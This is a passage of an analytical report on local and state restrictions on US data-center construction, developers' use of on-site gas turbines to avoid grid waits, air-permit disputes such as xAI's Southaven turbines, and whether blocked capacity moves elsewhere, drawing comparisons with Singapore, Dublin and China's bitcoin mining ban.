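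Michigan's towns and counties had enacted 45 moratoria, but the planned capacity they affected was effectively zero. Google's campus in the state, for example, sits on industrial land already zoned for data processing. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, doesn't apply to SpaceX's planned data center because the city removed that land from its limits.

One Pennsylvania township did delay a project. The developer, NorthPoint, needed a special exception, a kind of special-use approval, and the township adopted its pause before NorthPoint had applied. The pause covered the site, and NorthPoint could not avoid it. Local approval has slipped to 2027, but NorthPoint is still pursuing the project there.

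The 2.3 GW figure is rough. SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it was defending, so it has an interest in the result. Aton's August count of places moving to pause construction covered most states, compared with 17 in the audit, so the audit may have missed some places or used a stricter definition. The audit also left out the Texas permit pause and counted only the effects of moratoria, though residents can get rid of a data center without one.

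### Blocked and delayed projects

In 2026 Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, which already has about 233 data-center buildings. It planned four more on the site, totaling over 800,000 square feet. After residents objected, Amazon agreed with county officials in October to turn most of the site over to housing and other uses and never to build a data center there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. Counting only moratoria would leave out this case, because an agreement stopped the construction.

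Some developers also withdraw when a local government adopts or considers a temporary moratorium. In Apex, North Carolina, the developer of a proposed 250 MW campus withdrew after the town council adopted a one-year pause, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post by the cooling vendor Iceotope. *Another One Bites The Dust... (& Another One...)*, published in the campaigner's newsletter The Brockovich Report, describes a similar withdrawal near Brighton, Colorado, where the city council was moving toward a one-year pause. The companies behind that eight-building campus haven't explained their decision, and they can apply again.

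Data Center Watch, which tracks the political risks to data centers, counts contested projects whether or not there is a moratorium. It found 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to EC&M. It also found that the number of active opposition groups had doubled since the end of 2025.

The counts of seventy-five and three measure different things. "Blocked or delayed" covers both canceled projects and projects delayed by a month. Data centers also run late for many reasons. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late. The research firm Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by then. Most of the moratoria came later, so a project can face local opposition and open late without the opposition having caused the delay.

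Dollar totals exaggerate the effect further. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* cites a Bernstein Research estimate that opposition had "stranded" 38 GW of planned capacity, worth $380 billion, by July 2026. This figure is unrelated to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 38 GW of new capacity for 2027. The article compares the stranded capacity with an installed fleet of 15 GW, although other trackers put the fleet at 47 GW or more.

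A total like this mostly counts investment that companies have not yet made. Most of the cost of a gigawatt of data-center capacity is servers and networking, which a company can install at another site. Bernstein's figure works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's $38 billion, so it probably leaves out the chips. A tracker that included them could report nearly four times as much for the same projects. A dollar total that combines blocked and delayed projects also counts a six-month delay the same as a cancellation.

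Many of the blocked projects would never have opened anyway. McEntush (2026) says in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that developers routinely propose projects at several sites and that many have no customer. Requests from large users to join the main Texas grid grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW by June 2026, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis judged about 311 GW of an earlier total of 410 GW to be speculative, according to 莊's Chinese-language summary of its work in *AI數據中心泡沫破裂*. If a developer wants one data center, applies in four counties, and is turned down in three, a tracker would record three blocked projects even though the developer would still build the one it wanted.

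The same problem led to a claim in the spring of 2026 that companies had canceled or delayed half of the data centers planned for that year. The claim drew on data that counted only 5 GW of the planned 12 GW as under construction. 莊 reports that SemiAnalysis used satellite images to show that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. SemiAnalysis said its forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months for data centers that the big cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those that other firms build and rent out.

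SemiAnalysis, by contrast, may underestimate the restrictions' effect. It put the planned capacity affected by Maine's proposed moratorium at under 5 MW, but the bill covered only data centers of 20 MW or more, including the project in Jay. SemiAnalysis presumably didn't expect that project to open, or at least not soon.

### Goldman Sachs's forecasts and the 45% figure

On October 5, CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* reported that Goldman Sachs considered the outlook through 2027 "largely unchanged". The bank forecast 64 GW of US capacity at the end of 2026, 5 GW more than before, and 90 GW at the end of 2027, 5 GW less than before. But its forecast for capacity added during 2027 fell from 36 GW to 26 GW. Half of that drop is capacity it now expects to open before 2027. The other half may reflect opposition, but late equipment or slow grid connections could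 also explain it.

After the election, Goldman estimated that roughly 45% of planned US data-center capacity was in states where Democrats were likely to restrict data centers further, with about 25% in Texas alone. Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the moratoria, quotes the estimate. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) reached a similar number using the project tracker of Thomas's firm, Cleanview. Thomas warned that the results did not mean the end of the data-center boom.

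The 45% is the share of planned capacity in those states, not a forecast of how much construction will stop. Some of those projects already have permits, others were never likely to go ahead, and some governors may only attach conditions. Goldman expected any moratoria to be short-lived, according to newmoney's Greek-language article *Goldman Sachs*. Goldman also estimated that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would start up on schedule, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*. Restrictions would not necessarily be the cause of the delays.

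From January, Democratic governors will lead states with 77% of the 300 GW of data-center capacity that companies have announced for 2027 to 2030, according to *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy research firm Rystad Energy. But Rystad expects companies to build only 121 GW of the 300, and just 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval. If that share applies to all four years, governors could still hold up about 19 GW.

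### The Texas permit pause

Texas matters more than any other state because it has at least a quarter of the country's planned capacity. Abbott's August freeze covered only connections to the main Texas grid, which ERCOT operates. His permit pause, which the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) began on September 21, extended the hold to projects that planned to generate their own power. In the SemiAnalysis article *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) call a prolonged TCEQ freeze the biggest risk to SemiAnalysis's forecast.

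TCEQ resumed its permit reviews on November 17, two weeks after Abbott lost the election, according to Rystad Energy. The freeze had lasted eight weeks, during which developers could not get new permits but could keep building under permits they already had. ERCOT's pause continued. Its audit report is due by December 10, and the state's utility regulator is to meet a week later.

Hinojosa plans to start her promised halt to approvals on January 19. Because TCEQ has reopened, she will have to impose a new freeze on its permits instead of extending Abbott's, and developers have nine weeks to prepare. Rystad Energy points out that developers have reason to apply early for stormwater permits, which would let them clear land before a new freeze.

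Rystad expects a new Texas freeze to delay 1.5 to 3 GW, with the higher figure if it lasts until new state rules take effect in September 2027. Without a new freeze, it expects delays of about 1 GW nationwide. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* reports that Gordon Johnson, who runs the investment adviser GLJ Research, put the capacity at risk in Texas at 13 GW. Rystad's estimate rises to over 10 GW only if the pauses last another year.

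### Projects that developers never propose

Counts of blocked data centers leave out projects whose developers ruled out a county before applying there. According to Tom's Hardware, Archie Hall of The Economist, who visited Michigan and Ohio, told readers that moratoria were "much more bark than bite" for now and that the bigger risk was deterring new projects. He guessed that deterrence affects where companies build more than whether they build.

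Some companies say they have become choosier about projects. John Axelson runs Hunt Electric, a Minnesota contractor that has one data-center job on hold because of opposition. He told EC&M that before spending much time on a new project, the firm now asks where it is and how likely it is to go ahead. 莊 reports that SemiAnalysis has found that large operators pull out early from places with strong resistance and look for friendlier places or former industrial sites.

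Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a trend toward towns and states adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a particular project. This makes the Michigan result harder to interpret. Perhaps no developer ever wanted to build in the places with those 45 moratoria, or perhaps the moratoria led developers to stop looking there. SemiAnalysis's audit can't distinguish between these explanations because in both cases there is no project to count. A researcher could compare applications in towns with moratoria and in similar towns without them, before and after the votes. Even then, a drop in one town might only mean that developers had applied in a neighboring town instead.

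Any deterrence will also take years to show. The biggest cloud companies take an average of 5.3 years to complete a data center from start to finish, according to BloombergNEF, so a site they passed over in 2026 might have opened around 2031. The fastest AI campuses take under two years, so some of the effect could appear in 2028.

New terms for grid connections may deter more developers than moratoria do. Virginia will require a 14-year commitment and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt for contracts signed from January, according to Rystad Energy. That could come to $450 million for a 300 MW project. Similar rules already apply in states with more than half of planned capacity. They burden speculative developers most, and Rystad had already left most of those developers' projects out of its forecast, so the rules will probably shorten the queue for power more than they reduce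 construction.

### 2027, 2028 and later

Restrictions will stop very little of the data-center capacity due to open in 2027. By November 1, builders had started on roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 largest states, according to Barkin and colleagues. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than moratoria will delay.

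The outlook for 2028 is less secure because most of the work hasn't begun. SemiAnalysis expects the country to add 62.2 GW that year, close to 30% of it in Texas. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that if candidates who favored a pause won in every state where they were running, those states would contain roughly 30 GW of the 2028 capacity, compared with 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidates won. Texas makes up more than half of the 30 GW, and Hinojosa won there. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won in Georgia, told CBS she would immediately sign an order pausing new construction. In Oregon, Kotek had already extended her freeze on state land to air and water-discharge permits on October 9.

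Pauses could delay these 30 GW, but how much opens late depends on how long the pauses last and which permits each project still needs. If the pauses continue for another year, Rystad Energy expects the country to have about 170 GW installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, or 4% less. It expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

SemiAnalysis expects about 100 GW of data-center capacity to open in 2027 and 2028 together, while Rystad's figures imply about 72 GW. A loss of 7 GW would be hard to detect in national totals when forecasts differ by 28 GW, so project-by-project audits will remain the better evidence. The largest unknown for those audits is whether a new Texas freeze ends with the legislative session in May 2027, lasts until September, or continues longer.

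## On-site gas turbines as a way round the grid

In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI opened a data center in Memphis that ran on its own gas generators instead of waiting for grid power. This was unusual at the time, but by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all had projects that depended on the same approach.

### Why developers build their own plants

Most of these developers want to avoid waiting for the grid, and only a few are trying to get around a legal pause. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* puts the wait for a connection in northern Virginia at up to seven years. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that offer 500 MW for 2027 and later say they can't deliver it until 2029, often without paying a penalty. It calculates that the national grid will have no spare generating capacity by 2027, because a new gas plant now takes a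 utility at least four years to develop.

Many developers, including those at Abilene, use on-site power only until the utility connects them, then keep the generators as backup. Others, such as Meta at its Ohio campus, plan to stay off the grid permanently.

The US grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, with roughly six hours of outages a year, and an isolated plant needs spare generators to match that. In Shackelford County, Texas, a campus for OpenAI with 1.4 GW of IT capacity will have 2.3 GW of gas engines, with the extra capacity used for cooling and as spares. AI companies have reduced the need for spares by accepting more interruptions. A training run can save its progress and restart after a power failure, and Meta designs many of its AI data centers to be available only 99% of the time.

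### The equipment

Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, compared the main choices at the end of 2025:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time to get it | Cost per kilowatt | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | about 33–40% |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | somewhat lower |
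| Reciprocating engine (pistons, like a car's) | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | better than turbines at part load |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | weeks to install, once built | $3,000–4,000 | about 49–57% |

Utilities usually prefer a combined-cycle plant, which uses a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine and turns more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Data-center developers accept lower efficiency because a large combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build after the turbines arrive.

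The fastest option is truck-delivered equipment. GE Vernova says it can install its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbine in 14 days. At its first Memphis site, xAI rented 16 MW turbines and truck-mounted engines, which avoided the wait for new equipment to be manufactured. Engines are easier to buy than turbines but need more maintenance. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant made of 5 MW engines would need about 40 services a week.

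Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little of the pollution that causes smog, though they still emit carbon dioxide. They cost about twice as much as turbines, and nobody has run them at the scale AI companies now plan.

AI chips are also hard for a small power plant to supply because their power demand changes so quickly. At xAI's first site, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out generator shafts. The company installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings.

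### What a year's head start is worth

Suppose a developer can open a data center with 100 MW of IT capacity a year earlier by generating its own power. With cooling and other overhead, the site might draw 140 MW, or about 1.23 million megawatt-hours over a year at full load.

Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an article from SemiAnalysis, put the cost of an isolated power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, which makes $500 million here. The other inputs below are assumptions:

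- **Plant:** repaying $500 million over ten years at 10% interest costs $81 million a year, or $66 per megawatt-hour.
- **Fuel:** gas at $4 per million British thermal units, burned at 36% efficiency, costs $38 per megawatt-hour.
- **Maintenance:** $10 per megawatt-hour.

On-site power costs about $115 per megawatt-hour in total. If grid power cost $70, on-site power would cost $45 more per megawatt-hour, or about $55 million more over the year.

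Cloud companies earn $10 million to $12 million a year from each megawatt they rent out for AI. Microsoft agreed to pay $11.6 million per megawatt at one New Jersey site. So the 100 MW site would take in $1 billion to $1.2 billion in its extra year, about 20 times the added cost of the electricity.

The developer's gain is smaller than the revenue, because it also has to pay for the computers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt, servers and networking cost $520 million a year over a five-year life. That leaves $480 million to $680 million before paying for the building and staff. Electricity would have to cost nearly $400 more per megawatt-hour to cancel even the lower figure. A developer who already has the chips in storage gains more, because the chips age whether or not they have power.

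The case for staying off the grid permanently is weaker. Paying the extra $55 million a year for ten years would use up most or all of the first year's profit. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic because they count what AI companies can earn by selling model responses, up to $100 billion per gigawatt a year. That figure assumes all the computing is sold at today's prices, but computing used for training earns nothing until the company sells the resulting model.

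### How firm the plans are

In mid-2026, Thomas counted 59 US data-center projects that planned about 90 GW of their own generation, more than a quarter of all planned capacity. Of that 90 GW, only 2.2% was running, 1.2% was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% was announced or in early planning. Texas had the most, and five states accounted for 83%.

The first edition of the count, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, had found 46 projects totaling 56 GW, about 30% of planned capacity. Planned on-site capacity grew by 60% within months, but its share fell because developers were announcing grid-powered projects even faster. The generating capacity is also larger than the computing load it could support. At the Texas campus's ratio of engine capacity to IT capacity, 90 GW of generation would run about 55 GW of IT capacity.

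In some states, a permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its authorization in 26 days for a $900 fee, without having to show proof of a tenant, financing or equipment. Well-publicized projects can also stall. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas, once billed as the world's largest private grid, went months without noticeable construction in satellite images because the company had no tenant.

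Equipment orders are better evidence, since they cost money. Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, but they also describe buyers who pay deposits on turbines without having a site, and a resale market for equipment from failed projects. The energy-data firm Enverus forecasts far less, with on-site generation serving 22.5 GW of data-center demand added from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the US total (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). Ontiveros and colleagues expect more than half of new data centers to use on-site generation from 2028.

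The near-term estimates agree more closely. Both Thomas and SemiAnalysis expect about 3 GW in operation by the end of 2026. For the end of 2027, Thomas estimates between 5 GW if permits continue to cause delays and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant opens on time.

### Turbines and pipelines

Gas turbine manufacturers have sold out, and new buyers face delivery dates after 2030. Manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember earlier crashes. GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, but its yearly output later fell below 10 GW. Pandey and colleagues also point to the blades, which must survive extreme heat and which only four Western firms make in quantity.

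So far the shortage has changed what developers buy more than it has stopped them from building. Some pay extra for another buyer's place in the queue, and one such deal came to 46% above the original price with all costs included. Others use refurbished Boeing 747 engines, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has started making turbine blades itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Most new orders have moved to reciprocating engines, whose makers are expanding faster. INNIO, for example, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Transformers and switchgear, which a site needs whatever generates its power, may become the scarcer items.

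The generators also need gas. A Texas developer can build its own pipeline with approval from a single state regulator, although one landowner who refuses to sell access can force a new route. Pipelines that cross state lines need federal approval and take longer. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line for the utility plants that will power a Meta campus needs 19 months from application to opening.

### Air permits

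Air permits depend on a plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it would release if it ran at full power all year. Under federal law, a gas plant that could emit at least 250 tons of any regulated pollutant a year faces a major-source review, which can add years. The developer has to model the effect on local air, install the best available controls and take public comment. A plant that could emit at least 100 tons a year also needs a federal operating permit.

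For most gas plants, the emissions limit that matters is the one on nitrogen oxides, which form smog. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a well-controlled plant reaches the 250-ton limit at about 259 MW. The limit is lower in places that already fail federal air standards. In Dallas and Houston it is 25 tons, which a similarly controlled plant would reach at about 26 MW.

Developers can stay below the emissions threshold for a permit by accepting a legal cap on running hours or fuel. They can also apply in a state with easier permitting. Virginia requires a permit above 40 tons of nitrogen oxides, while Texas has standard permits for some equipment.

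The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened one part of these rules in January 2026. New large turbines that run constantly must now meet a strict limit on nitrogen oxides, which in practice requires catalytic controls from the first day. The EPA also stated that turbines need permits even if they are portable. But a portable reciprocating engine that leaves the site within 12 months still doesn't count as a stationary source, so a developer could open a data center using truck-mounted engines while its application for a permanent plant is pending.

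### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines. On August 1 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits, and the department found none. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives this history from the opponents' side, since SELC's lawyers represent them. The county argued that temporary turbines needed no permit.

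In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines permanently. Aerial photographs in April showed 35. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in operation. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue. xAI removed 20 turbines, and in July the county approved the other 15. Opponents appealed, but a local board dismissed the appeal as moot.

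By then xAI was planning a second data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis near the Mississippi border. Two weeks after the county's approval, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the new building. The data center was still in Tennessee, but its electricity now came from a plant regulated by Mississippi. That month, Mississippi regulators told xAI that its generators counted as "mobile" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, according to DeSoto County News. The state allowed the generators to run without an air permit for up to 12 months.

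xAI had installed at least 27 turbines in Southaven by December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. In January, days after the EPA's rule, it applied for a permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1.2 GW. Nobody spoke in favor of it at a three-hour public hearing in February, according to SELC. Mississippi's permit board approved it unanimously three weeks later.

The NAACP sued in federal court on April 14, alleging that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the major-source threshold. The nearest homes are half a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, another source from the plaintiffs' lawyers. In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It claimed the power to end such lawsuits and called the turbines a matter of national security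 because the Pentagon and other agencies use AI.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could not end the lawsuit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. On October 30 she refused xAI's request to dismiss it and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules. In *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects an appeal with large consequences for other data-center lawsuits. Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the government asked the court for permission to appeal on November 30.

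The rulings did not shut anything down. The judge had not decided whether xAI broke the law, or ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continued. Mississippi's regulator said that the judge's opinion did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. By then the state had allowed 69 temporary turbines. The company says it will remove them by July 2027 as the permanent plant replaces them, so they may be gone before the courts decide the case.

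Fines might not have deterred xAI either. The NAACP seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation, or about $45 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the total would be about $1.2 billion a year, which starts to matter even for a project this large. Opponents got the first site's extra turbines removed and may have hastened the change to a permanent plant with better pollution controls, but there is no sign that they slowed xAI's computing.

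### Which opponents on-site power gets past

On-site power is most effective as a way round a pause on grid connections. Abbott's August freeze in Texas did not apply to off-grid projects until his permit pause covered them. On-site power also weakens ratepayers' complaints, since an off-grid data center needs no new power lines from the utility. Those complaints can return if the site later connects to the grid, as many developers intend.

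On-site gas turbines do not help a developer get around a building ban, because a county that refuses a data center also refuses the power plant next to it. The plant's noise and exhaust give the county more reasons to refuse. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Sterling, Virginia, entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025. Some residents live within a few hundred feet and compare the noise, which continues day and night, to jet engines.

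On-site power also gives opponents an air permit to contest, and they can win major changes that way, as at Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The developer applied in November 2025 for two gas plants, each with an emissions cap just below the 250-ton threshold. The state's environment department thought the caps were too close to the threshold to enforce, and the public sent in about 7,155 comments. In April the developer withdrew the applications and switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The state's supreme court paused the proceeding on the new permit in August and refused in September to let it resume. The gas pipeline is also late, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect the campus to reach full power until mid-2028.

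The delay may be useful to anyone trying to slow AI. But the developer addressed the pollution complaint without giving up any computing, as happened at Greenidge.

Some states have made even this kind of fight harder. A 2025 Ohio law gives on-site power plants a 45-day approval process with no public notice, hearing, or duty to consult local officials. In Wyoming, some developers put their plants in existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review. Opponents there may have to rely on zoning or a lawsuit after the turbines have started.

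## Whether blocked data centers are built elsewhere

A developer that cannot get round a refusal can take its project somewhere else. Leakage is the share of blocked capacity that a developer builds at another site or powers in another way. The term comes from climate policy, where it describes factories that move abroad to escape a carbon tax. The formula is simple:

capacity removed = capacity blocked × (1 − leakage rate)

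The leakage rate, meaning the share of blocked data centers that are built elsewhere, depends on when it is measured, because a replacement may open years after the original would have. Leakage can be close to zero a year after a ban and close to 100% five years later.

### The next county, another state, another country

A developer that moves to the next county usually keeps the same utility, state regulators and customers. It loses the time it spent on the first application, unless it applied in several counties at once, as many developers do. Such a move barely slows AI development. xAI's move to Southaven was even smaller, since it moved only its turbines across the state line.

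A move to a more distant state takes longer, because the developer needs new permits and a new place in the queue for power. But the owner, the chips and the AI company using them stay the same. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy partly credit such moves for the speed of American construction. Developers avoid political obstacles by choosing friendly states, often far from big cities. The researchers warn that this is getting harder, since legislators have proposed bans even in lightly regulated states such as Georgia and Oklahoma.

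A move abroad has larger consequences. An American company may need a federal license to ship the chips, and it must protect its models in a foreign building. The United States also loses some of its power to inspect, tax or regulate the site, which should worry AI-risk advocates who hope to regulate data centers later. Nat Purser predicts in Asterisk that a US moratorium would send construction to places with weaker environmental standards.

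### Singapore and Johor

Critics of moratoria cite Singapore most often. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the government had approved 768 MW of data centers on state industrial land in five years, up from 307 MW in the previous five. In 2019 it told the industry that it would release no more state land for data centers for the time being and would not allow new ones on state land already in use.

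The pause did not stop projects that already had approval. Google opened its third Singapore data center in August 2022, and Meta expected to open one in 2023, according to JLL, a property consultancy. Singapore began to relax the pause in July 2022 but has rationed new capacity since. Four operators won a total of 80 MW in 2023, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. In a second round, which opened in December 2025, the Singapore Economic Development Board and another agency provisionally awarded four operators 200 MW.

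Meanwhile, data centers spread through Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore:

| Date | Johor's operating capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 MW | JLL (2025) |
| 2024 | about 397 MW | AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) |
| July 2025 | 487 MW | DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW | Cushman & Wakefield, in EdgeProp |

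These firms count differently, so the growth from one row to the next is approximate, but the figures still allow a rough estimate of the leakage rate. Singapore had been approving about 154 MW a year, so a three-year pause might have blocked about 460 MW. Johor had added 387 MW by 2024, or 84% of that amount, and 1,100 MW by mid-2026, or about 240%.

A leakage rate can't exceed 100%, so much of Johor's growth must have had other causes. Even if the pause and the later rationing blocked twice as much as estimated, Johor would have added more than Singapore lost. AMRO, a research body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, mentions the pause as one of several causes. Malaysia also has cheap electricity and plentiful water, and both American and Chinese companies see it as neutral ground. DC Byte describes typical Johor campuses of 200 to 300 MW. Each would equal a fifth to nearly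 a third of Singapore's total capacity in 2021, so Singapore would probably have refused most of them anyway.

The timing of the leakage is clearer than its rate. Two years into Singapore's pause, Johor had almost no data-center capacity, and most of its growth came after Singapore had started accepting applications again. Someone measuring leakage in 2021 would therefore have concluded that the pause was working.

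Singapore's pause began before the AI boom and mostly affected ordinary cloud services, which needed to be near the city's customers and undersea cables. Johor was close enough, so the move was more like one to the next county than to another continent. Frontier AI developers can build much farther from their users, but they need far more power in one place. Johor's operating data centers combined have about as much capacity as Amazon's single site for Anthropic in Indiana.

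### Dublin and Amsterdam

In July 2019 Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers for a year. They then allowed limited growth in designated areas. In 2022 the Dutch government paused permits for hyperscale sites nationwide, and it later confined such sites to parts of two northern municipalities.

In late 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told network operators to consider whether the local grid could supply each new data center. EirGrid, the national operator, then said it expected to offer no new connections around Dublin until 2028. The regulator has since moved toward accepting data centers that bring their own generation, which is also how American developers get around connection pauses.

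Data-center capacity in Dublin and Amsterdam has kept growing, but Dublin's growth has slowed. Knight Frank (2026), a property consultancy, expects Dublin's operating capacity to rise 12%, from 1,266 MW in 2025 to 1,421 MW in 2027. It expects growth of 30% in Amsterdam, 73% in Paris, 74% in London and more than 160% in Milan. Developers moving projects from Dublin to other cities would produce this pattern, but so would a general rise in demand that Dublin's grid couldn't serve. City totals don't show where the refused developers went, so they can't be used to calculate the share of blocked capacity that was built elsewhere.

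These limits resemble American grid pauses more than Singapore's land policy did. They also lasted, which suggests that governments can hold out for years against developers. But Dublin and Amsterdam are hubs for European internet traffic, which gave developers a reason to wait or to build where they still could. A company choosing where to train a model has less reason to stay.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

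China's crackdown on bitcoin mining is the best-documented case of computing leaving a country. The government announced it in May 2021, and provinces shut down mines through June. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's monthly share of mining from the internet addresses of machines in large mining groups.

China had 44% of the world's mining power in May and none that the center could detect in July. The network's total computing power fell by 38% in June, then rose by 20% over July and August, recovering about a third of the loss. By the end of the year, computing power had returned to its earlier peak.

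Most of the growth in other countries' shares of mining in the center's figures came from China dropping out of the total. Between April and August, the US share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. China had 46% in April, and removing it would have raised the US share to 31% and Kazakhstan's to 15% even if no machines had moved. Only the remaining few points reflect new mining in those countries by August. Some of the later recovery also came from miners buying new machines, since each machine earned more after so many competitors had disconnected.

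In September 2021, China suddenly reappeared in the data with 22% of the world's mining. The center concluded that many miners had kept working in secret by routing their connections through other countries. By that measure, a little under half of China's earlier mining power may have survived the ban, though the data cover only part of the network.

Mining is probably easier to move and hide than AI. A miner can put machines in a shipping container, plug them in near any cheap source of power and use a slow internet connection. A rack of AI chips needs liquid cooling and fast links to thousands of others. A gigawatt AI campus is visible in satellite images, so secret operation is the part of China's experience least likely to recur.

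American moratoria also differ from China's mining ban because they stop data centers that have not been built, while China shut down machines that were already running and whose owners had good reason to move them quickly. Chips ordered for a blocked data center can be sent elsewhere as easily as a miner's machines, but only if another building with power is ready for them. A national ban on construction would leave few such buildings in the United States, so computing capacity would move abroad only as fast as data centers could be built there.

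### What a year's delay is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to explain where companies put AI data centers. It estimates the twelve-year value of a 100 MW site in each of ten countries, accounting for equipment, construction, power, taxes, revenue and the time the site takes to open. In the model, an American site is worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay lowers that value by $543 million, compared with $441 million for doubling the price of electricity and $338 million for losing state tax breaks.

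The United States ranks second of the ten countries, after the United Arab Emirates. If every American project took a year longer, it would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The model's estimated time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The model leaves out the early stage of finding land and getting local permission, when opponents usually have the most influence.

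That result doesn't mean that today's moratoria push companies abroad, because they delay only a few American projects. A company that loses a year in Michigan can consider Ohio or Texas as well as the Emirates. The differences between countries are also small. The Emirates' advantage over the United States is 3.5% of the site's value, while a 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5%. The study calls its conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. It also argues for more construction in democracies, so its emphasis on delay serves that argument.

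The wait for a grid connection is often longer abroad than in the United States. Drawing on the International Energy Agency and local reporting, Phillips-Robins and colleagues list waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, and five to seven in the United Kingdom. The usual American wait is one to three years. Malaysia is an exception, with a fast-track program that can approve power in as little as 12 months, according to S&P Global Ratings findings reported in The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters 'reset mode' as resource, funding realities bite*.

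### Licenses, model security and money

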